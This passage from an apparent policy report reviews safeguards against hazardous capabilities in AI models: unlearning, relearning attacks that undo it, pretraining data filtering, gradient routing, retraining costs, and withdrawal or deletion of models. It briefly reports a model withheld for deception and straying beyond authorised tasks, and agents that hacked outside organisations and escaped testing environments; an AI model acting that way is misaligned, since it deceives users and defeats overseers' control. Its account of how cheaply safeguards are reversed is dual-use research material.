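In the cleanest version of the test, evaluators divide the hazardous questions into two parts that share as little information as possible. After the model has unlearned both parts, they train it on one and test it on the other. This training doesn't contain the answers to the test, so a large rise in the score means the model still had them after unlearning.

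### How earlier methods fared

Most unlearning methods have failed to withstand adversarial training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that even the best ones have consistently been reversed within dozens of steps, a tiny fraction of the training needed to build a model. Methods that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

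Several groups have found that further training can restore an unlearned capability. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested a number of well-known methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and none prevented the model from relearning WMDP biology once the testers had tried enough training settings. A method can look robust if the testers choose the wrong settings. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a common method called NPO cut Zephyr-7B's biology score to 26%, but three passes through the relearning data brought it back to 51%. The paper reports that its own method prevents this recovery.

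Recovery can also happen by accident. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes research in which a very small amount of training on unrelated material restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model unlearned with RMU. The researchers also tested an attack that changed no weights, and it raised the WMDP biology score to 64.7%, slightly above the 64.4% measured before unlearning. They concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as ordinary safety training, because both mainly hide knowledge. A company that downloads an unlearned model and trains it on its own harmless documents could therefore restore a hazardous capability without knowing it.

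### Newer methods in 2026

Several papers from 2026 report much better resistance. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also offer an explanation of why the older methods failed. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many kinds of text share, and only slightly along the rest. Standard unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and further training quickly reverses those changes. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that training reverses along direction k is about:

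1 − exp(−a × σₖ² × T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of training steps and a is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time training has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant directions from the loss calculation, which pushes unlearning into the minor ones. They called this Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) and combined it with two existing techniques. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) instead used Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which zeroes the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.

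| Model and WMDP subject | Method | Original score | After unlearning | After further training | MMLU, before → after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 65.1% → 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | MCU combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 65.1% → 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 65.1% → 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | MCU combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 65.1% → 64.7% |
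| Qwen2.5-14B, cybersecurity | RMU | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.8% → 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, cybersecurity | FRP | 58.3% | 42.9% | 41.7% | 78.8% → 66.8% |

The MCU results on Llama are the most encouraging. After further training on related hazardous questions, the biology score was still close to chance, at 26.4%, and the model had lost less than one point on MMLU. Much of the improvement came from one of the existing techniques, which had already cut the biology score after further training from 58.8% to 29.7%. The result also depends on how many directions the developer removes. With two instead of eight, the score was 36.7%. Xiao and colleagues found similar benefits on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, but they acknowledge that resistance to jailbreaks and other ways of recovering knowledge needs separate work.

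The FRP result is weaker than it looks. The cybersecurity score didn't rise after further training, but the unlearning had left more than half of the original margin above chance. The model also lost 12 points on MMLU. Chen and colleagues used only harmless material for the further training, so the test shows resistance to accidental recovery but not to a deliberate attempt.

Comparisons with RMU also need care, because RMU's results vary so much between papers. Li and colleagues used RMU to lower Yi-34B's biology score to 30.7%. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same model still scored 51.2% after RMU. RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by almost 20 points in one paper and Qwen2.5-14B's by less than one point in another. The choice of model and settings can make RMU look much better or worse, so a new method's absolute scores are more informative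 than its lead over RMU.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not All Change Is Damage* that even a low score after further training may be misleading. A model might resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. This would be a serious drawback for an open-weight model, which people download partly to adapt. Their method trains a model to resist relearning removed material while still learning new tasks. On average, it reduced relearning by around 30 percentage points and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5. But the tests used facts about fictional authors and general-knowledge questions, which are much narrower targets than a capability in virology.

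None of this establishes that unlearning would work on a frontier model. The largest model in the table has 14 billion parameters, and Lizzo and Heck list scaling unlearning to hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters among the field's open problems. No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it relies on unlearning to control a hazardous capability. The main safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for their strongest models are classifiers, vetting and monitoring. A developer could be using unlearning without announcing it, but then outsiders would have no results to judge it by.

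### What removal cannot guarantee

Bogen and colleagues argue that a model's outputs might still be unsafe even if a method removed every trace of the forget set, because models generalise. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still generate something very like Mickey Mouse, partly because the training data included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. Similarly, a model trained without any papers on a dangerous chemical might infer much of the missing material from ordinary chemistry.

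Users can also supply the missing information themselves, for example by pasting a technical document into the prompt and asking for an explanation. The model then needs only general scientific knowledge and reasoning ability, which the developer wanted to keep. WMDP can't detect this problem because its questions are short and come without documents.

A harmless answer can also complete a harmful plan. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who knows everything needed to make a toxic molecule except the details of one innocuous reaction. Changing the model's weights can prevent this only if the model stops explaining the reaction to everyone. Bogen and colleagues therefore warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

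This objection applies most to experts, who have the most to combine with a model's answers. A novice who doesn't know which document to find, or which reaction is missing, gets much less help from a model without specialist knowledge. Unlearning could still reduce the number of people able to cause harm, even if it did little to stop a well-staffed weapons programme.

### Damage to nearby knowledge

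Unlearning also tends to remove knowledge the developer wanted to keep, because a model draws on the same dual-use knowledge to help researchers and attackers. Li and colleagues found that RMU largely preserved college-level biology and computer science but caused large losses in introductory virology and computer security.

Their choice of retain set made this worse. They had prepared retain sets of harmless biology and cybersecurity text, but they used Wikitext because RMU worked better with it. Text too close to the forget set helped the model relearn what it had lost. However, Wikitext's general encyclopedia articles gave the method almost no information for distinguishing hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

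Losses like these barely change an overall MMLU score. If scores in two of the 57 subjects fell by 30 points each and the others stayed the same, the average across subjects would fall by only about one point, which is the size of the drop Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr-7B.

Wang and colleagues measured the damage more directly, using MMLU questions on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Zephyr-7B scored 60.8% on these before unlearning and 42.4% after RMU. With the paper's own method, which tries to limit changes to directions that the retained text hardly uses, it scored 48.7%. The two methods removed almost the same amount of hazardous knowledge:

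| Method | Hazardous knowledge removed | Nearby harmless knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64% | 51% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 65% | 34% |

Each percentage is a share of the model's original score above chance. For the hazardous questions, it is averaged over biology and cybersecurity. The newer method would be the better choice under the necessity step, since it improves safety as much and harms legitimate users less. But it still leaves about a third of the hazardous knowledge in place and removes about a third of the model's measured knowledge in neighbouring subjects, a loss that a biology student or a security engineer would notice.

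The MCU results suggest that the damage can be smaller, since the model lost only 0.6 points on MMLU after unlearning biology. But that is an overall score, so the loss in virology could still be substantial. Papers on unlearning should report scores for the closest harmless subjects separately.

Unlike a filter's refusal or rerouting notice, unlearning also gives users no sign that it has affected an answer. A doctor or student may get a confused or mistaken answer and may not realise why.

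### Hosted models

Unlearning suits a hosted model because it can reduce how much the model helps attackers. Users normally can't retrain a hosted model or alter its activations, so suppressing the knowledge may be enough even if it remains in the weights. An attacker who gets past the output filter then still faces a model that performs poorly on the dangerous subject.

The main exception is a developer that lets customers train their own versions of a hosted model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes a method, K-FADE, whose edit does not withstand full retraining but can be reapplied after the customer's training, which largely preserves the effect. The developer can reapply it only because it still controls the servers.

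Li and colleagues suggested reducing the burden by giving the public an unlearned model and giving approved researchers the original. Wang and colleagues' method would make this easy because it stores the edit in small added modules that the developer can remove to restore the original model. But if the developer keeps the original, someone who steals its weights gets the hazardous capability intact, so unlearning no longer protects against theft.

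Whether unlearning is effective enough depends on Uᵢ, the cautious estimate of residual risk. Nobody can yet calculate Uᵢ from these results, because a drop in WMDP score doesn't measure how much expected harm has fallen. A better study would give novices either the original or the unlearned model and compare their progress on practical tasks, much as Hong and colleagues compared novices with and without language models. Until someone does this, a developer can use unlearning as an extra layer of protection but has little basis for replacing a filter with it.

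### Open-weight models

Unlearning would be more valuable for an open-weight model, because its developer can't protect it with filters or access checks after release. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and even a small amount of training undoes unlearning done with the older methods.

The earlier invented example, with 3 expected deaths a year and a threshold of 1.5, shows how much this matters. Suppose that unlearning prevents 80% of the harm from attackers who can't restore the capability and none of the harm from those who can. If nobody can restore it, as with a well-run hosted model, the residual risk is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If attackers who can restore it account for a share s of the original harm, the residual risk is:

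3 × (0.2 × (1 − s) + s)

This is above 1.5 when s exceeds 37.5%. The share could rise very quickly after release, because one skilled person can restore the capability and publish the altered weights for everyone else. Unlearning with the older methods is therefore suitable only in the weak sense that it might delay some attackers, and it is unlikely to be effective.

If the MCU results hold up on larger models, they could change that assessment for models not yet released. Before publishing the weights, a developer could give independent testers a copy and ask them to recover the capability by any means they choose. The testers should have a realistic and large training budget, since attackers can work on the published model for as long as they like.

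## Retraining without the hazardous data

A developer who doubts that unlearning will last can remove the hazardous material from the training data and train a new model on the rest. An attacker can't recover knowledge that the new model never learned, through a jailbreak or any other method, as they might if the knowledge were only suppressed. They would have to train the model on the subject, which takes suitable texts as well as computing time.

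But data filtering has to happen before training. A developer that discovers a hazard in a finished model has to pay for the whole training run again and decide what to do with the original in the meantime.

### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the best-known public test of data filtering. The team, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, tried to produce models that were ignorant of the biology covered by the WMDP questions. Its filter had two stages:

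1. Blocklist: a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the WMDP biology topics. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the project. Any document with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data, as about 92% did.
2. Classifier: a small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and rejected those it scored as hazardous.

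The first stage only looks up words, so it can screen more than 400 million documents with little computing. The classifier then processes less than a tenth of them. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computing as training a model.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a final phase with more specialised material. One model got unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak filter" model had the same main-phase data as the strong filter model, but in the final phase the team used the classifier to decide which of the documents caught by the blocklist to remove.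 This removed only 4.96% of documents and kept nearly half of those the blocklist had caught. The strong filter probably discarded a lot of harmless biology in order to miss less of the hazardous kind.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, almost as high as their unfiltered model's score of about 50%. They therefore used 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone, and a second set of 1,076 questions in which the model rated each answer separately.

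On the first set, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. On the second set, the filtered models scored close to chance. The team saw no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension in the filtered models.

Filtering did much better than circuit breaking when the team tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training withstood. Further training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models unchanged but quickly disabled circuit breaking. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own harmless purposes is therefore unlikely to restore the capability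 by accident.

The main weakness of filtering, which unlearning shares, is that the model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

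O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document by searching may not gain much from a model trained on it. This is reasonable when a single passage contains the answer, but less reassuring when an AI agent can find and combine hundreds of papers, which the models in this study were too weak to do.

The study also does not show how much specialists would lose. Its tests of harmless knowledge included high-school and college biology but left out virology, which overlaps too much with WMDP. Adding false information about biological threats to the training data did not strengthen the effect. It often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps by making them more familiar with the subject.

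### Larger models and finer filters

Frontier models are far larger than these, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a series of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small know too little about weapons for a test of removing that knowledge, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They compared a document filter, which discards a whole article if it is too medical, with a token filter, which hides only the medical words and phrases.

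Both filters worked better as the models grew. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with little or no loss in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also found that, at 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took up to 13 times as much further training as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* also used document filtering, but its results suggest a much larger advantage.

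Two other studies show how widely such measurements vary. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medicine from models trained on educational web pages. *DETER* also tested an addition to filtering in which, after every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made it worse at predicting them. Both studies measured how much more training a model needed to predict text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model.

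| Study | Model size | Method | Further training needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | RMU | 13 |
| | | Filter for biology only | 85 |
| | | Filter for biology and related subjects | 92 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters | Document filter | 0.10 |
| | | Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 |
| | | Token filter | 0.23 |
| | | Document filter with reverse steps | 2.09 |

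The reverse steps made filtering about 20 times harder to undo. But undoing the document filter on its own took only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, while Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens to undo a filter on a much smaller model. Differences in the training data may explain part of the gap, and so may Glarou and Jaggi's use of whichever training settings restored each model fastest. The ability to predict the text of medical papers is also easier to recover than medical competence, since a model can improve at prediction partly by learning how such papers are written. A figure such as 300 million tokens therefore depends on the filter, the tester and the measure, and can't be applied to another model.

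Glarou and Jaggi also measured the damage to nearby knowledge. In their largest model, document filtering raised the error by 1.27 units on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general questions. They wanted the model to keep its knowledge of biology, but the error there rose about a third as much as it did in medicine.

Document filtering may also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, while the token-filtered models learned to tell the two apart at least as well as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

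### Protein models and the price of recovery

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biological models. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, give the example of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. A protein language model similarly learns to predict hidden parts of a protein's sequence, which helps researchers estimate what a mutation will do. The same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

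Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins. As with ordinary language models, the effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered version's gains in predicting viral mutations were only 36% as large as the unfiltered version's, while its gains on other mutations were 99% as large.

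Further training on the removed proteins then restored almost all of what the models had lost. For the largest model, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or $47 to $79 of rented computing. The price rose with model size, and a model with 650 million parameters needed only 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs. The same model needed only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs to recover on proteins from the viruses that the researchers classed as pathogens of concern.

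Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect data to be the limiting factor. Building WMDP's harmless questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and a collection of dangerous texts might be harder to assemble.

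That argument doesn't help with protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public. For language models it is plausible but untested, and a single group that assembled the texts could share them or publish a retrained model. The results from Maiwald and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because their models needed data from a viral family to become good at predicting it. Controlling access to the most dangerous data could therefore keep filtering effective for longer.

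### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A filtered model is less useful to the virologists and security engineers who need the missing knowledge. Training a separate model for each group would multiply the cost. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced gradient routing (*Gradient Routing*, 2024), which offers a way to get a model with the knowledge and one without it from a single training run.

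A gradient shows how to change each weight so that the model makes smaller errors on the current text. Ordinary training applies these changes throughout the model. Gradient routing confines the changes from hazardous text to a reserved group of weights that the developer can later remove. The version tested by Shilov and colleagues treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled hazardous changes only the reserved weights.
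- Text labelled harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text with no clear label changes all the weights as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to get the restricted version, or keeps them to get the full one.

Gradient routing tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model learns from it. In gradient routing, the reserved weights have already specialised in the subject, so an unlabelled hazardous document mostly changes those weights, and much of what it teaches is removed when those weights are deleted. In the Wikipedia experiment, the restricted model needed 92 million tokens of further training to regain its biology knowledge, the same as with the broader filter. Gradient routing required about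 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. They add a small module for each subject to the model's layers. The output of a layer is:

Output = core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + …

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. The researchers compared five of these with five separately filtered models and found that they performed similarly but needed only a fifth as much training in total. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module removed more of its subject in larger models.

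Roland and colleagues also removed half of the labels. With its modules off, their model predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The filtered models did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Even a model at 60% is far from ignorant of these subjects, but the researchers suspect that small models predict specialist text mostly through their general command of language. They tested only how well the models predicted text, and they used just half a million tokens when they tried to restore the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

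A developer of a hosted model could switch the modules on for verified users, and a developer of an open-weight model could delete them before release. But as with unlearning, a thief who takes the complete model also gets its hazardous capabilities.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a related method for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Further training puts hazardous knowledge into removable experts, while the copy in the original experts is meant to decay. If this works on large models, developers could avoid retraining them from scratch. But the original copy has to disappear, so the method needs the same relearning tests as any unlearning method.

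### The cost of retraining a frontier model

The leading developers don't publish what their training runs cost, but a rough estimate is possible. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an hour on an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs $4 and that training uses 34% of the chip's peak speed. That comes to about $3.30 per exaFLOP. A standard rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For one *Deep Ignorance* model, the calculation is:

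6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations, or about $75,000

The two larger runs below are assumptions about the scale of a frontier model.

| Training run | Operations | Computing cost | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One *Deep Ignorance* model | 2.3 × 10²² | $75,000 | 11 minutes |
| Smaller frontier model | 10²⁶ | $330 million | 34 days |
| Larger frontier model | 10²⁷ | $3.3 billion | 344 days |

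A developer with a million such chips, or fewer but faster ones, could finish the larger run in about a month. It would then have to turn the new model into an assistant and repeat the safety tests. Three to six months is a reasonable guess for the whole process, if the first attempt succeeds. Meanwhile, the developer couldn't use those chips to train its next model.

Filtering is far cheaper if the developer plans it from the start. It would add less than 1% to the cost of training, or under $3.3 million for a $330 million run. The share should be even smaller for a large model, because the cost of screening a document doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train a filtered model first and then add the dual-use material to a second version for approved users.

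By the same arithmetic, undoing the filter on a frontier-scale open-weight model that cost $330 million to train would cost roughly $180,000 to $1.4 million, plus the cost of the data. The low figure is based on the 300 million tokens used against the *Deep Ignorance* models, about 0.055% of their original training. The high figure is based on the largest protein model, which took about 0.25% to 0.42% of its original computing to recover. A state could afford this, but most amateurs couldn't. The estimate could be far off in either direction, because the share rose with model size in the protein study and fell in Rathi and Radford's.

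The hazardous original still exists during the months of retraining. In the earlier invented example, the model adds 3 expected deaths a year. Six months of use would add 1.5 expected deaths without safeguards, 0.5 with the output filter, and 0.1 with restricted access. Suspending the model would reduce this to zero if the weights are secure, but users would lose about 20 million hours of work.

Retraining therefore can't be the first response to an urgent hazard. It also has to pass the necessity step when compared with whatever measure controls the risk in the meantime. If restricted access is good enough for six months, it will probably be good enough for longer. Retraining is then justified only if the new model would burden users less than the restriction does. It might, since the public would get back a model that lacks only one field of knowledge, while users lose 200,000 hours a year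 under restricted access.

Retraining may also bring less benefit than expected, because an open-weight model with the same hazardous capability may be available by the time it is finished. If the original model was open-weight, existing copies would stay in circulation even after retraining.

### Skills that filtering may not separate

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise scientific knowledge because a model learns it from a small share of its training documents. Even then, removing enough material can be difficult. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of its margin above chance, with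 no significant loss on harmless tests.

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse at Anthropic, later explained why the company had not adopted filtering as its main defence against these weapons. Removing only the most specific material had little effect, and removing enough to make a difference would probably have meant losing a lot of ordinary biology and chemistry. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models became better at doing their own research. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how good the filter was or how much science the model would have lost.

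Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), however, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had filtered an open-weight model's training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the large developers are "incredibly secretive" about this filtering.

Cybersecurity is likely to be much harder. To find a security flaw in a program, a model has to follow what the code does with each input and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended, which is the same skill it needs to fix an ordinary bug. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes AI's particular strength at finding flaws in public code to the availability of large training datasets. A filter could remove articles about hacking, but the model would still learn from the code itself,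 and few people would want a coding assistant trained without code.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether filtering can make a model worse at finding software flaws without making it worse at programming. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module comes closest, but they trained it on research papers and tested how well the model predicted more of them. Their Lisp module shows that a developer can isolate one programming language, but a model without Lisp can still reason about programs in other languages, and finding flaws requires that general ability. They acknowledge that it may be impossible, by any method, to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it.

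The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. To start investigating this for cybersecurity, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one of them without any texts on hacking, and compare them on finding security flaws and on everyday programming. It should repeat the comparison after both models have practised on programming tasks, since practice might teach the filtered model the skill that the filter was meant to prevent.

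Until someone runs such a test, the case is stronger for a narrower filter that removes working malware and step-by-step accounts of attacks. Such a filter might hinder a novice who wants to copy an attack, but it would do little to stop someone who can ask the model to examine a program and work out the rest.

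## Withdrawing a model and deleting its weights

When the available safeguards are too weak and a retrained model is months away, a developer can take the hazardous model out of use. It can withhold the model before release, suspend an existing service, recall copies it has supplied, or destroy the weights. People often call all four "withdrawing" or "pulling" a model, but they differ in how much harm they prevent and how easily the developer can reverse them. Only destroying the weights is permanent. Compared with a well-secured suspension, it adds little protection except against theft and a later decision to bring the model back.

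### Four kinds of removal

| Measure | What it prevents | What remains possible | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding before release | Use by the public | Theft, and accidents inside the company | Release the model |
| Suspending service | Use through the developer's servers | Theft | Switch the model back on |
| Recall from the market | Use of copies that customers return or disable | Theft, and use of any other copies | Supply the copies again |
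| Destroying the weights | Use, theft and reinstatement, if no copy survives | Rebuilding the model | Train it again |

Withholding a model before release usually disrupts users least, because nobody has come to depend on it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

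GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its conduct, not a hazardous capability. Misuse filters and identity checks do little to stop a model from deceiving honest users. Better training can address this, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so users probably waited only a few extra weeks. A developer that withholds a model because of a hazardous capability can't expect the next version to solve the problem, since that version will probably be more capable, but the delay does give the developer time to build safeguards.

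A withheld model can still do damage while the developer tests it. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the legal problem as models escaping the testing environment.

Suspending a hosted model works quickly but interrupts everyone who has built something on it, including people in other countries. While the US government was keeping Claude Fable 5 out of service in June 2026, the European Commission warned that the export controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

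Recall matters when copies of a model exist outside the developer's servers, for instance at a cloud company or on a customer's machines. The EU AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back from those who deploy it, taking it out of service or disabling it. It defines withdrawal more narrowly, as stopping a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A provider can recall or withdraw a system without deleting its weights.

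### How long a suspension can last

A suspended model's safety depends on how securely its weights are stored. Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes in *The Deletion Remedy*, an article on court-ordered deletion, that anyone who steals the weights gets the model's capabilities without paying for the training.

In the earlier invented example, the unprotected model adds 3 expected deaths a year and the threshold T is 1.5. Suppose that each year there is a chance q that someone steals the suspended weights, and that a stolen copy does as much harm as the unprotected model. Counting a full year of harm in the year of the theft, the expected harm in year t is:

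3 × (1 − (1 − q)ᵗ)

If q is 2%, the expected harm is 0.06 deaths in the first year and 0.55 in the tenth. If q is 10%, a more cautious assumption, the expected harm is 0.3 deaths in the first year, 1.41 in the sixth and 1.57 in the seventh. Even at 10%, the developer could keep the weights for six years before suspension stopped being effective enough.

The formula may understate the danger, because a thief who can break into a leading AI company is probably more capable than the average attacker. But it also assumes that a stolen copy stays equally dangerous for years. Once an open-weight model with the same capability is available, perhaps within months, a stolen copy adds very little danger. The case for deleting the weights to prevent theft is therefore strongest soon after the developer discovers the hazard, which is also when investigators most need the model.

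A developer can also protect a suspended model better than a working one, which has to run on many connected servers. The developer can encrypt the suspended model's weights, store them on a disconnected machine, and divide the key among several people so that no single employee can restore the model. If the danger grows, destroying the key has the same effect as deleting the weights, as long as no other copy of the weights or the key exists.

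### Deletion orders for unlawful data

Since 2019, American regulators have required companies to delete models because of how the companies had obtained or handled data, not because of dangerous capabilities.

The first case was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused it of harvesting personal information from Facebook users after falsely telling them that it did not collect anything identifiable. The company had used the data to train algorithms that targeted political and commercial advertisements. In its final order, the FTC required the company to destroy the data and any "algorithms or equations" derived even partly from it.

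Wilf-Townsend traces the orders that followed. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures, because it had misled people into thinking it deleted their photos when they closed their accounts. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built with children's data it had improperly collected through a weight-loss app. The FTC imposed similar terms on the camera maker Ring in 2023, but allowed it to keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible. The agency also used similar terms in several cases against data brokers up to January 2025.

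The FTC did not order companies to delete their models every time. When it charged Amazon in 2023 with keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant, the settlement barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve models but let it keep its existing models.

The 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closest to being about what a model does. Much of the harm came from the system's operation, because Rite Aid's biased face recognition system misidentified customers as criminals. But the order still defined what Rite Aid had to delete by its origin, covering the customers' photos and videos and any model derived from them.

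These orders are weak legal precedents because the FTC obtained almost all of them through settlements, and no court had ruled on the remedy when Wilf-Townsend wrote. Private litigants have also begun to ask for model deletion. The New York Times, in its copyright suit against OpenAI, has asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its articles.

### Wilf-Townsend's test

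Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule. It requires developers to delete a model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. The rule was not obviously unjust to Cambridge Analytica, whose models probably got most of their value from the Facebook data, but it could be very unjust to the developer of a large language model. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, the rule would have required OpenAI to delete all of GPT-4.

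Any litigant with a small claim could then threaten a company's existence and demand a settlement out of all proportion to the harm. Wilf-Townsend proposes that judges and agencies consider four matters before ordering deletion:

1. Share of value: roughly what the model is worth, and how much of that comes from the unlawful data. If the data accounts for most of the value, deletion is probably appropriate.
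2. Culpability: whether the developer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, or acted carefully and in good faith.
3. Balance of hardships: how the harm of keeping the model compares with the harm of destroying it, including the effects on the public.
4. Alternatives: whether something less burdensome would be adequately effective, such as further training, output filters, unlearning or a compulsory licence fee.

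Culpability and hardship can justify deleting a model even when the unlawful data contributed little to it. The balance of hardships draws on cases about buildings that extend onto a neighbour's land. American courts usually let the building stand and award money if the intrusion is small, demolition would be expensive and the builder did not know about the boundary. A developer that unknowingly bought a dataset containing a few unlawful files is in a similar position, as long as the model is unlikely to do the victim much further harm.

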